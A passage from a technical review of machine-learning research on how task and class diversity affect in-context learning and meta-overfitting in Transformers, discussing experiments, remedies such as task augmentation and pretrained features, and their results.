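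In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer Transformer on only three tasks and tracked how it learned to recognise them. Each task had its own random assignment of 32 labels to 64 classes of item. The model saw four labelled items and then had to label a fifth item from a different class, so it could not copy the answer. Its accuracy rose in three steps. At first it ignored the examples and scored 30–40%, roughly what it would get by guessing which of the three tasks applied. It then used the labels in the sequence, regardless of which items they belonged to, and reached about 75%. Finally it paired each item with its label and reached 100%. The model learned only these three label assignments, so its training did not prepare it for a fourth.

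### The first experiments

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated why language models learn in context without being trained on episodes. They trained a Transformer on sequences of eight labelled Omniglot drawings followed by a query. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorize the labels or look them up in the sequence. In 90% of the sequences, the query's character appeared three times among the eight drawings.

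They then tested the model on 2-way 4-shot tasks with held-out characters. Going from 100 training characters to 1,600 raised its accuracy on these tasks and weakened its recall of stored labels. Adding rotated and mirrored copies, for 12,800 classes in all, raised accuracy further. Some of that last gain may have come from symmetrical characters, which look the same after rotation and so end up with several labels. Having several labels for the same character also encourages in-context learning. Accuracy was only slightly higher on training characters with new labels than on held-out ones. Besides many classes, the model needed training sequences that repeated the query's character.

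*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch et al., 2022) varied the number of tasks instead. It made each task from the MNIST digits by multiplying the pixels by a random matrix, which scrambles every image in the task the same way, and shuffling the ten labels. The Transformer had to label each image in a sequence after seeing the earlier images with their correct labels.

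The model's behaviour went through three phases as the number of training tasks grew. With few tasks, it did well on training tasks from the first image but did not improve as it saw more of the sequence. This memorization overfitting is possible because the model can identify the task from the scrambling pattern. With more tasks, the model improved along the sequence, but only on training tasks, so it was recognising those tasks. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it also improved on new scramblings, including scrambled pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST.

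All 8,192 tasks came from the same ten digits, but each matrix in effect creates ten new classes instead of recombining old ones. This seems consistent with the argument that classes matter more than episodes.

The learned procedure worked across datasets but did poorly on photographs. After 99 labelled examples, it scored 73.7% on MNIST, 62.2% on Fashion-MNIST and 19.4% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. A network trained by ordinary gradient descent on the same examples scored 70.3%, 50.8% and 14.8%.

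Training on more tasks also delayed learning. In one run, the error stayed almost flat for about 35,000 steps before it dropped, and this plateau grew longer as Kirsch and colleagues added tasks. Some models with very many tasks were still on the plateau at the 50,000-step limit. An experimenter who stopped there could easily conclude that too much diversity does harm, when the model only needed more steps or the larger batches that shortened the plateau.

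### A threshold in the number of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem in which both recognition and inference have an exact ideal form. A task is a list w of eight weights drawn from a normal distribution, and each answer is y = w · x plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The model sees up to 16 inputs in turn and predicts each answer from the examples before it. Training uses a fixed pool of M tasks.

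The lowest possible training error comes from averaging over the stored tasks, with more weight on those that fit the examples so far:

$$\hat w_{\text{stored}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i}, \qquad p_i = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}\big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

For new tasks, the ideal predictor assumes that w could be any draw from the full normal distribution. This gives ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line that pulls the weights slightly towards zero:

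$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where the rows of X are the example inputs and y is the list of their answers.

A case with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose the pool holds two tasks, with weights −1 and 2, and that every example happens to have x = 1 and no noise. The table gives each predictor's estimate of the weight:

| Examples seen | New task, true weight 1: stored average | New task: ridge | Stored task, true weight 2: stored average | Stored task: ridge |
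|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.94 | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 0.98 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

The stored average predicts a stored task correctly after one example, whereas ridge regression needs many. If the task is new, further examples only make the stored average put more weight on the wrong answer.

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer Transformer on 128 million sequences for each pool size. With up to about 64 tasks, its errors closely matched those of the stored average. With 1,024 tasks, it did better than the stored average on new tasks but worse than ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks, it matched ridge regression.

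The threshold here is the number of tasks above which training on more sequences from the same tasks moves the model closer to ridge regression rather than further from it. For this Transformer, it lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. With 32,768 tasks, the model had seen each one about 3,900 times and still did not specialize in them.

Above the threshold, the model handles training tasks and new tasks the same way, so there is almost no gap between its errors on them. The gap is small partly because the model is less accurate on the training tasks than the stored average would be.

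The threshold doubled each time the number of weights in each task doubled, from roughly 16,000 tasks with 8 weights to 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32. This growth is slow compared with that of the space of possible tasks, which is exponential. A smaller, four-layer Transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that model wider or deeper raised it. Larger models therefore seem to need more tasks, which fits the finding that a bigger image network hurt the Transformer on Omniglot. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse.

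### Many tasks, or tasks far apart?

In that experiment, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on one region of the task space and tested them on the rest. Each task is again a list of weights. Here there are ten, and they form a vector of length 1, so each task is a point on a sphere. Training tasks lie within an angle φ of a fixed central point. They are all much alike when φ is 15° and can lie anywhere on the sphere when it is 180°.

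Goddard and colleagues combined 12 angles with 10 pool sizes, from 4 tasks to 2,048, and trained four models for each combination, or 480 in all. They tested each model on new tasks near the central point and on tasks at the opposite side of the sphere. The results fall into three regimes:

| Training pool | New tasks near the centre | New tasks on the opposite side |
|---|---|---|
| Few tasks | Poor | Poor |
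| Many tasks, narrow angle | Good | Poor |
| Many tasks, wide angle | Good | Good |

The effect of widening the angle depends on the number of tasks. With few tasks spread over a wide angle, models did badly even inside the training region, probably because the tasks were too sparse. Making tasks more different from one another without adding any can therefore hurt performance. This may be one reason studies that measure diversity by distance disagree with studies that count tasks.

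With plenty of tasks, the change from specialized to general behaviour came at about 120°. A region that wide contains about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions but only 75% in three, and the change came near 120° in both, so the share of the space covered does not seem to determine the angle at which it happens. Although the region leaves out little of the sphere in ten dimensions, the missing tasks are the ones furthest from the training region. For a test task at 175°, a predictor that only considers training-region tasks could at best choose one that is 55° away. Its squared error would be about 0.85, on a scale where the worst possible is 4, whereas the Transformers had errors close to zero.

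The angle at which the change occurred depended on the type of problem but not on the depth of the network. Adding noise moved it to about 135°, as did replacing regression with a two-class problem. For a small nonlinear function, it was 60° or 135°, depending on how the parameters were sampled. Goddard and colleagues also found that when the support set was short, models trained on narrow regions beat ordinary least squares on tasks from their own region.

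These models generalized with at most 2,048 tasks, far fewer than the threshold found by Raventós and colleagues, but the two numbers measure different things. Goddard and colleagues counted a model as general if its error was below a cut-off at the end of training, whereas the earlier threshold depends on which way further training moves the model. The models in the Goddard study also saw about 7 million sequences, compared with 128 million in the earlier work.

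### What closing the gap costs

Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, calculated the errors on seen and unseen tasks separately. Each of their tasks is a direction a in a d-dimensional space, and the answer depends on the input only through its component along that direction, g = a · x/√d. In their experiments, the noise-free answer is

$$y = \frac{\sqrt 3}{2}\,g + \frac{\sqrt 2}{4}\,(g^2 - 1).$$

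They compared two simple learners, each with one layer of attention, the operation a Transformer uses to combine information across a sequence. The kernel learner expands every input into a long, fixed list of features and then trains the attention layer on those. The feature learner applies attention to the raw inputs and then passes the result through a curve that it learns. With d = 32, the kernel learner's attention layer has about 312,000 adjustable weights, compared with 1,024 in the feature learner's.

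With 24 training tasks and an unlimited number of training sequences, the calculated mean squared errors are:

| Learner | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learner | 0.035 | 0.357 | 0.321 |
| Kernel learner | 0.023 | 0.671 | 0.648 |

Always answering zero would give an error of 1. The kernel learner fits the seen tasks better and has twice the gap. More training cannot close either gap, since 24 tasks can cover at most 24 of the 32 directions. Tripuraneni and colleagues' diversity condition implies the same limit.

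Gu and colleagues then kept the number of training sequences at 1.2 million, set d to 24 and raised the number of tasks from 24 to 192. The gap narrowed for both learners. For the feature learner, this was mostly a real gain, because the error on unseen tasks fell and the error on seen tasks changed little. The kernel learner also improved on unseen tasks but got worse on seen ones. For long support sets of L examples and a pool of N₀ tasks, the errors on seen tasks are approximately

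$$E_{\text{feature}} \approx \frac{5}{3}\cdot\frac{\min(d, N_0)}{L}, \qquad E_{\text{kernel}} \approx \frac{N_0}{L}.$$

Going from 24 tasks to 48 therefore doubles the kernel learner's error on seen tasks but doesn't change the feature learner's. The kernel learner does better than the feature learner on seen tasks only up to about 40 tasks.

The calculation relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but the calculation's predictions matched the experiments closely. Real Transformers have many layers that are all trained together, so the formulas probably do not apply to them directly.

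### Does in-context learning fade with longer training?

Some of Chan and colleagues' models used the sequence at first and later relied on stored labels. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) trained similar models for much longer and found that in-context learning could appear and then vanish. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that a mixed strategy replaced it. The network took the possible labels from the sequence but matched them to images using what it had stored in training. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences. Minegishi and colleagues' model also went through a stage of using labels without their items, but it later learned to use the whole context.

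The change can also run in the other direction. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) reports that a model trained on Omniglot relied first on its context and later on its weights, while a model trained on sine waves did the reverse.

Task diversity seems to determine whether the general solution fades. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), models trained on few tasks memorized them immediately, while models trained on a moderate number first approached the general solution and then drifted away from it. Models trained on many tasks often kept generalizing to the end of training. Raventós and colleagues saw the same pattern in their small Transformer. Below the threshold, its predictions first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it. The turning point came later with larger task pools, and quadrupling the number of tasks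 roughly doubled the time to reach it.

One of several explanations, reviewed in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), is that in-context learning is at first more accurate for rare classes, until the model has seen enough of each class for its stored knowledge to become more accurate. Turnbull and Simon (2026) propose in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that the general solution is an unfinished version of the memorized one.

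They studied learners with fixed features on the regression problem of Raventós and colleagues. Such learners pick up simple patterns in the data before complicated ones. They start by predicting from the average training task, $\hat\mu$. Next they learn a rule that is roughly

$$\hat w \approx \hat\mu + \frac{d}{L+d+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i x_i - \frac{L}{d}\hat\mu\Big),$$

where L is the number of examples and each of the d inputs has variance 1/d. The sum is a crude estimate of the new task's weights, because y times x averages to w/d. When $\hat\mu$ is zero, the rule recovers a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the true weights on average, or 96% with 96 examples and three weights. It works on tasks from outside the pool because it uses only the average of the training tasks and, in its full form, how widely they spread in each direction. To recognise individual tasks, the learner needs finer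 statistics of the pool, such as its skewness and kurtosis (how lopsided it is and how heavy its tails are). Learning those takes far more data, and as it happens the error on new tasks rises again.

If this is right, a model trained on a small pool of tasks should generalize when the pool has the right shape. Turnbull and Simon built a pool of only four tasks with three weights each, centred on zero and spread equally in every direction, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Their network did almost perfectly on new tasks and showed no sign of memorizing after a billion samples. They also trained 12-layer Transformers on 256 tasks, far below the earlier threshold for eight weights. With ordinary random tasks, the model generalized and then began to memorize. Reducing the pool's excess kurtosis to 30% of its normal value delayed memorization, and when they removed the excess kurtosis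 entirely, the model kept generalizing for the whole run.

They conclude that what matters is how closely the pool resembles a normal distribution, not how many tasks it contains. The experiments support this well for artificial tasks. But someone collecting photographs cannot adjust the kurtosis of their classes, and when tasks are drawn at random, the number still matters a great deal because adding draws brings the pool closer to the distribution.

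Raventós and colleagues argued that undertraining alone could not explain their threshold. When they trained the small Transformer four times as long, the threshold did not move, and above it the learning curves looked like those of a model trained on unlimited tasks. Turnbull and Simon's theory implies that a learner with fixed features eventually memorizes any finite pool of tasks. Both can be true if memorization would take longer than any practical training run, or if a Transformer runs out of room to store the tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) similarly distinguishes two thresholds. One depends on which of two ways of learning develops faster, and the other on how much the part of the network that recognizes tasks can represent. Changing the training recipe could move the first threshold, but the second should stay the same however long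 training lasts.

### How much of this applies to image classes?

The direction of the effect probably holds for image tasks, but the thresholds do not, because they depend on the number of weights in a task, the model and, at least in some cases, training time. For photographs, the counterpart of the number of weights would be the number of independent features, which nobody knows. Image episodes also share classes, so a pool of 8,192 independent tasks is closer to 8,192 classes than to 8,192 episodes.

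The Omniglot results on fading come from Chan and colleagues' design, which uses permanent labels, so they do not measure whether a model trained with reshuffled labels could also drift from inferring tasks to recognising familiar classes. The effect of the number of classes may be more robust, since *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) also found stronger in-context learning in artificial data with a larger number of rare classes.

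Perhaps the closest experiment to a long stream of images comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*. They trained a sequence model to predict the next camera frame as an agent moved through computer-generated mazes. One training set covered 128 mazes and another 32,000, with 320 million frames in each. The scores below are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, where higher is better:

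| Training mazes | Frames seen first | Seen mazes | Unseen mazes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 18.54 | 17.54 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 10,000 | 26.00 | 21.52 | 4.48 |
| 32,000 | 1 | 16.80 | 16.37 | 0.43 |
| 32,000 | 10,000 | 25.05 | 24.65 | 0.40 |

With 128 mazes, the difference grew as the model saw more frames, as expected if it was identifying which memorized maze it was in. A difference of 4.48 decibels corresponds to nearly three times the squared error. With 32,000 mazes, the model did slightly worse on the training mazes and much better on new ones.

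Wang and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the error of each strategy in a simplified setting. The bound for recognition includes the mismatch between the new environment and the most similar stored one, which more context cannot remove. The bound for learning a new environment shrinks with the square root of the context length but grows with the complexity of the environment. In a separate pole-balancing experiment, a model trained on only four environments did better on new ones at an early checkpoint than at the end of training.

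Predicting frames is a different problem from classification, and two collection sizes are too few to locate a threshold. No published study appears to report one for meta-continual image streams. The four-dataset comparison offers only weak evidence. The Transformer's gap nearly disappeared between Omniglot, with 963 training characters, and CASIA, with 6,400, so a threshold for that model and format might lie between those sizes if the two kinds of handwriting are similar enough to compare.

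## What narrows the gap?

The surest remedy for having too few training classes is to collect more, but this is often impossible. Researchers have tried four alternatives: making new tasks from the existing classes, restricting what the learner can change, using features from a network trained on far more data, and pooling many small datasets. Most of these studies report accuracy only on held-out tasks, which can rise without narrowing the gap if accuracy on training tasks rises just as much.

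### New tasks from old classes

An easy way to get more training classes is to rotate the images and treat each rotation as a new class. Photographs of violins rotated by 90°, for example, form a separate class from upright violins. With all three quarter turns, the 64 training classes of miniImageNet become 256. The network then has to distinguish the rotations, so it may keep features that it didn't need for the original classes. Ordinary augmentation also rotates or flips images but keeps their labels the same, so the network learns to ignore the rotation. Treating rotations as new classes helps with learner overfitting but not with memorization, because a network can store fixed labels for 256 classes as well as for 64.

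Yao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation*, blend examples instead. Their method, MetaMix, is for learners like MAML that take gradient steps in the inner loop. The inner loop runs as usual on the support set. The outer loop then scores the adapted network on mixtures of a support example and a query example:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_s + (1-\lambda)x_q, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \lambda y_s + (1-\lambda)y_q.$$

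Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1, and x is either the image itself or its representation at a randomly chosen layer. Suppose the support example is a lemon with features (4, 1), the query is a bus with features (0, 3), and λ is 0.25. The mixture is

$$0.25\,(4, 1) + 0.75\,(0, 3) = (1,\ 2.5),$$

and its correct label is 25% lemon and 75% bus. A network that gives exactly those probabilities has a loss of 0.56. One that answers "bus" with 99% confidence and gives lemon the other 1% has a loss of 1.16, so blending discourages overconfident answers. For a small two-layer network with squared error, Yao and colleagues show that the effect is roughly that of a penalty on the weights that the inner loop fits. Adding the support examples to the outer loop unblended would achieve little, they argue, since the inner loop has just been fitting them.

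A companion method, Channel Shuffle, replaces a random part of one class's features with the corresponding features of another class, but keeps the first class's label. Making the same replacement in the support and query sets in effect creates a new class.

Yao and colleagues argue that MetaMix works against both forms of meta-overfitting. The case for memorization has a weak spot. They prove that blending makes the answers depend more on the support set, by an amount equal to

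$$H(\hat y_s \mid \theta, x_s),$$

which is the network's uncertainty about the support labels before it adapts. They consider this unlikely to be zero. But a network that has memorized fixed labels is almost certain of them. In Yin and colleagues' fixed-label Omniglot test, MAML scored 99.2% before adapting, so the guaranteed improvement would be close to nothing in the case where it matters most. Such a network could also label the mixture of lemon and bus from memory. Blending may slow memorization down before it sets in, but shuffling the labels is a more dependable cure where the problem allows it.

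Interpolation can also cross from one task to another. Take lemons from one task, with features near (4, 1), and violins from a second task, with features near (2, 5). Blend each lemon with a violin in equal parts, in the support set and the query set alike. The blends lie near

$$0.5\,(4, 1) + 0.5\,(2, 5) = (3, 3),$$

and they can serve as one new class with a single label of its own. MiniImageNet's 64 training classes make 2,016 pairs, and each pair could supply a class like this. The target here is learner overfitting, since the learner meets more classes.

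Blending training tasks fills in the space between them but can't produce a task that lies outside it. In the three-feature example, every training task had w₃ = 0, so any average of them also has w₃ = 0. The limit is probably softer for images, because real networks are not linear and telling blended pictures apart may require finer features than telling the originals apart.

### How much do rotation and mixing help?

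Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation*, tested both on 5-way 1-shot tasks from miniImageNet. They applied rotation to a prototypical network and MetaMix to the first-order version of MAML, and measured the gains against ordinary image augmentation. The scores are held-out accuracies in percent:

| Method | Image network | No augmentation | Image augmentation | Task augmentation |
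|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network, rotation | Four layers | 31.4 | 44.8 | 42.6 |
| Prototypical network, rotation | ResNet-10 | 43.5 | 51.7 | 56.3 |
| Prototypical network, rotation | ResNet-18 | 45.7 | 57.1 | 59.3 |
| First-order MAML, MetaMix | Four layers | 43.5 | 44.4 | 46.1 |
| First-order MAML, MetaMix | ResNet-10 | 46.8 | 52.2 | 53.3 |
| First-order MAML, MetaMix | ResNet-18 | 42.9 | 51.8 | 54.9 |

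Ordinary image augmentation added between 5 and 11 points for the two larger networks, more than either special method added on top of it. Lee and colleagues trained without augmentation, so crops and flips alone might remove some of their 77-point gap on CIFAR-100.

Rotation lowered the small network's accuracy by 2.2 points. The same four-layer network gained 2.5 points from rotation on the bird photographs of CUB, so too little capacity for the extra classes doesn't seem to explain the loss by itself. Perhaps a small network can learn the extra classes only when the original classes are all birds.

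The baselines are weak, which makes every remedy in the table look better. First-order MAML with the four-layer network scored 43.5%, whereas Finn and colleagues reported 48.1% for it in 2017. Even with MetaMix, it reached only 46.1%. Gains of one or two points on 20 test classes would be uncertain even with stronger baselines, though here they are mostly in the same direction across both tasks and networks. On 5-shot tasks, MetaMix added about two points with each of the three networks.

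Neither method takes much computation, but both add settings to tune. Rotation also makes no sense where orientation carries no information, as in microscope images.

### Pruned networks and noisy gradients

Wang and colleagues' own method leaves the data alone and disturbs the network. Before the inner loop, they delete a few of its weights, so that the remaining ones have to relearn part of the task from the support set. They do this several times with different amounts deleted, and the outer loop adds the gradients from the pruned copies to the ordinary gradient. The most effective version deletes the weights w for which

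$$\left| w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right|$$

is largest. This product estimates how much the loss on the queries would change without the weight, so the method removes whatever the network relies on most.

With ResNet-18, pruning raised first-order MAML from 51.8% to 56.2% on the miniImageNet tasks in the table. Wang and colleagues also plotted accuracy throughout training. The learner with no augmentation had the highest accuracy on training tasks and the lowest on validation tasks, and both image augmentation and pruning largely removed this pattern. The pruned learner fitted its training tasks better than the augmented one and also did better on new classes. This is encouraging because a remedy can also narrow the gap just by making the learner worse at its training tasks.

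Pruning also improved accuracy when the test tasks came from a different dataset. First-order MAML trained on miniImageNet scored 36.3% on a bird dataset. Image augmentation lowered this to 33.9%, while pruning raised it to 37.7%. But training with three pruned copies takes about three times as long per step (0.41 seconds instead of 0.14 for the small network). A lighter version, which updates the network only from the copy with the highest loss, took about as long as plain training and kept most of the gain, reaching 55.4% on miniImageNet.

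*Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting* instead adds random noise to the gradient steps, for tasks whose labels never change. The noise is meant to steer training away from a memorized solution. On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot, the method reaches 82.4% accuracy, compared with 7.8% for plain MAML. On miniImageNet it reaches 32.6%, which is above plain MAML's 26.3% but below the 43.6% for Yin and colleagues' penalty.

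These results deserve little weight. The MAML baselines match, to the decimal, figures that Yin and colleagues or Rajendran and colleagues had already published, and those two groups built their tasks differently. The paper describes fixed groups of characters, but the 7.8% comes from a test with redrawn groups. When Pan and colleagues ran MAML with fixed groups, they got 22.5%. The table for the robot-hand photographs also lists 82.36%, but the text gives 73.1%. One variant uses the gradient from a test task to guide training, so its scores are not held-out results.

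### Letting only a simple statistic change

A model learning from a stream needs features that suit new classes and an update rule that works on them. *Learning to Continually Learn with the Bayesian Principle* removes the problem of learning an update rule by using Bayes' rule instead. In its method, SB-MCL, the neural networks stay fixed while the stream arrives, and Bayes' rule updates only a probability distribution over z, a list of numbers that describes the current episode.

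One of the fixed networks turns each labelled example into an estimate ẑ of these numbers and a precision P. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high value means a confident estimate. If the current belief about z is a normal distribution with mean μ and precision Λ, the next example changes it to

$$\Lambda_t = \Lambda_{t-1} + P_t, \qquad \mu_t = \frac{\Lambda_{t-1}\mu_{t-1} + P_t\hat z_t}{\Lambda_t}.$$

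After two examples, the mean is

$$\mu_2 = \frac{\Lambda_0\mu_0 + P_1\hat z_1 + P_2\hat z_2}{\Lambda_0 + P_1 + P_2}.$$

Let z be a single number, and start with μ = 0 and Λ = 1. The first example gives the estimate 2 with precision 1, and the second gives 4 with precision 2:

1. After the first example, Λ = 1 + 1 = 2 and μ = (1 × 0 + 1 × 2) / 2 = 1.
2. After the second, Λ = 2 + 2 = 4 and μ = (2 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 4 = 2.5.

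In the opposite order, the mean moves to 8/3 and then to the same final value, 2.5. A learner that moved halfway towards each new estimate would also end at 2.5 in the first order, but at 2 in the opposite order, because its later examples partly overwrite its earlier ones. This overwriting is a simple form of forgetting. The Bayesian update can't forget in this way, because μ and Λ retain all the information about z in the estimates and precisions.

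This works only for the exponential family, a limited set of distributions that includes the normal distribution. By a classical theorem, these are the only distributions whose data fit without loss into a summary of fixed size, however many examples arrive. The exact distribution over a neural network's weights is not in this family. SB-MCL therefore relies on networks trained in the outer loop for the hard part, which is turning images into something a simple distribution can describe.

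The outer loop still trains those networks on the same few classes, and the update cannot recover a feature that they have lost. The four-dataset comparison shows how much this matters, because it included two special cases of SB-MCL, GeMCL and the prototypical network. SB-MCL reduces to the prototypical network when there is no prior belief and every example has the same precision, which makes μ a plain average. Both methods made almost no errors on training tasks from Omniglot and CIFAR-100.

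On Omniglot, these two exact methods had a gap of 3.8 points, compared with 13.7 for the Transformer and 24.7 for OML. On CIFAR-100, their gap was nearly as large as that of the other methods. A plausible explanation is that the features carried over fairly well on Omniglot, where most of the gap came from the learned way of using them, but failed to carry over on CIFAR-100. An exact update would then help on Omniglot but hardly at all on CIFAR-100.

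The classification versions of SB-MCL can't ignore their support sets, so they are also safe from memorization overfitting. On other problems, SB-MCL can still overfit this way because it passes z and the query to a network that produces the answer. That network could learn to ignore z, just as the plain CNP ignored its summary of the support set in the pose problem.

A fixed update is also less flexible. With about 99,000 celebrities to train on, the Transformer had a held-out error of 30.0%, compared with 33.3% for GeMCL, so a learned update seems to work better once there are enough classes to learn it from. However, meta-training GeMCL is less computationally demanding than meta-training OML or ANML, because it needs no second derivatives and can process a whole stream at once, as the order of the examples doesn't affect the result.

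### Starting from features learned elsewhere

If the features are what fails on CIFAR-100, better features should help, and they do. Zhao and Gong replaced the small image network with CLIP's image encoder, kept its weights frozen, and meta-trained only a linear layer and the learner on top. The table shows held-out accuracy in percent, first with everything trained from scratch and then with CLIP:

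| Method | CIFAR-100 | Omniglot | MS-Celeb-1M | CASIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OML | 10.1 → 64.4 | 75.2 → 90.4 | 57.5 → 72.8 | 96.8 → 81.5 |
| Transformer | 17.2 → 62.7 | 86.3 → 94.4 | 70.0 → 78.4 | 99.6 → 93.8 |
| Mamba | 18.3 → 67.1 | 87.7 → 95.9 | 68.1 → 77.0 | 99.5 → 93.1 |

These are accuracies only, but they limit how large the gap can be, because it can't exceed the held-out error. The Transformer's held-out error on CIFAR-100 is now 37.3%, and its gap when trained from scratch was 82.8 points. Whatever its accuracy on training tasks, the gap has shrunk by at least 45 points, more than with any other remedy here.

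On CASIA, the Transformer's error on new Chinese characters rose from 0.4% to 6.2% with a frozen CLIP encoder. A small network trained on about 6,400 characters had learned the features that separate characters. CLIP, trained on pictures and captions from the web, had not, and freezing it prevented it from learning them. Pretrained features therefore help most when there are few training classes, and they can do harm when the training set is already large enough.

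CLIP's pretraining data almost certainly included the 40 CIFAR-100 classes held out from meta-training. The dataset consists of common animals, vehicles and household objects, and 400 million captioned pictures must include many of each. If the network were trained from scratch, a good score on the held-out classes would mean that it had learned features from 60 classes that also suit the other 40. With CLIP, a good score means that 60 classes are enough to learn how to use features that may already separate all 100.

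The results across datasets are weak evidence of prior exposure. Performance improves a lot on the everyday objects in CIFAR-100, improves moderately on Omniglot's characters and on celebrities, and gets worse on isolated Chinese characters, which are probably rare among captioned pictures. This pattern fits that explanation, but CIFAR-100 also had the most room to improve.

Meta-training can also fail at the part it still has to learn. On the same CLIP features, CIFAR-100 accuracy ranged from 52.8% for RWKV-4 to 69.1% for RWKV-7, two versions of a sequence model with a fixed-size state. RWKV-4's memory of the stream fades at a fixed rate, while what RWKV-7 keeps depends on the input. A simple control would be a nearest-average classifier on CLIP's features, without meta-training. If it did as well as the Transformer, the 60 training classes would have contributed nothing.

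Prior exposure doesn't matter to someone who only wants a working classifier, as long as the new classes resemble what the encoder has seen. With CLIP, the Transformer scored 87.0% on new car models after meta-training on only 116 others, but 53.9% on new aircraft variants after meta-training on 62 others. Web captions may name car models more often than aircraft variants, or the aircraft may look more alike.

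### Many small datasets instead of one large one

In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) widened the range of training data. They trained a Transformer called GEOM on Meta-Album, a collection of 30 small image datasets, three from each of ten domains. They mostly used the version with 40 pictures per class. They left out one domain at a time, trained on the other nine and tested on the missing one with 5-way 5-shot tasks. For comparison, they trained the same model on ImageNet, which has about eight times as many pictures.

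The table averages their accuracies over the three datasets in each domain, in percent:

| Domain tested | Trained on the other nine domains | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Large animals | 70.9 | 94.9 |
| Human actions | 60.7 | 79.6 |
| Manufacturing | 72.3 | 82.4 |
| Vehicles | 45.4 | 52.0 |
| Small animals | 62.0 | 64.1 |
| Printed characters | 32.1 | 34.2 |
| Remote sensing | 73.5 | 71.7 |
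| Plants | 55.8 | 53.6 |
| Microscopy | 47.2 | 44.5 |
| Plant diseases | 74.7 | 65.0 |
| Average | 59.5 | 64.2 |

ImageNet training did better on 17 of the 30 datasets and by almost five points on average. Much of its lead comes from classes ImageNet already covered. Braccaioli and colleagues compared the class names and found that more than half of the large-animal classes match or closely resemble an ImageNet class, and that the human-action classes also overlap considerably. Without those two domains, the averages are about equal, at 57.9% and 58.4%, even though the small datasets contain far fewer pictures.

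Both models read their images through a frozen network pre-trained on ImageNet, so even the "left-out" domains were not wholly new to the features. The choice of features also affects the comparison. With CLIP in place of that network, ImageNet training led on 19 of the 30 datasets and overtook Meta-Album training on remote sensing, with 85.4% against 75.3%. This weakens Braccaioli and colleagues' suggestion that ImageNet training struggles on remote sensing because satellite pictures look so different from ordinary photographs.

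More datasets did help. Averaged over all 30 test sets, accuracy rose from 53.3% with nine training datasets to 56.3% with 18 and 59.5% with 27. Large animals gained 18 points over that range and printed characters only one. Related classes helped more than any number of unrelated ones. When Braccaioli and colleagues trained on four fifths of the classes in every dataset and tested on the rest, the average was 70.9%, and large animals reached 95.9%. (Some of these test sets have only five classes, so individual results are unreliable.)

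In another experiment, by Braccaioli and colleagues, adding classes helped much more than adding pictures of existing ones. They trained on three sizes of Meta-Album, without printed characters, and tested on six outside datasets. Going from about 540 classes to 1,965, still with 40 pictures of each, raised average accuracy from 49.9% to 65.3%. Keeping nearly the same classes but using more than 17 times as many pictures raised it only to 65.6%. The first step also added pictures, since each new class brought 40, but extra pictures alone made little difference in the second step.

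The extra pictures did affect the course of training. With 40 pictures per class, validation accuracy peaked within the first third of the run and then fell, while with the larger set it kept rising. Repeating pictures, as well as classes, therefore seems to contribute to meta-overfitting. The decline hardly shows in the final scores because Braccaioli and colleagues kept the best snapshot of each run.

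Mixing domains within a task did not improve accuracy. When a task could contain classes as different as a beetle, a truck and a diseased leaf, average accuracy on the left-out domains was 58.7%, slightly below the 59.5% when each task drew on a single dataset. Such different classes are probably too easy to tell apart for the model to learn fine distinctions.

### Teaching a learner to tell datasets apart

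When the training tasks vary widely, a starting point that suits handwriting recognition may not suit bird classification. Some learners therefore adjust to the kind of task before they adapt to its classes. *Task-Level Contrastiveness for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2025) helps them identify the kind of task without labels showing which dataset it comes from.

They represent each task by a list of numbers z, for example the average of its support features. They then make two versions of every task by swapping some support images for query images of the same classes. For the two versions i and j of one task, the extra loss is

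$$-\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

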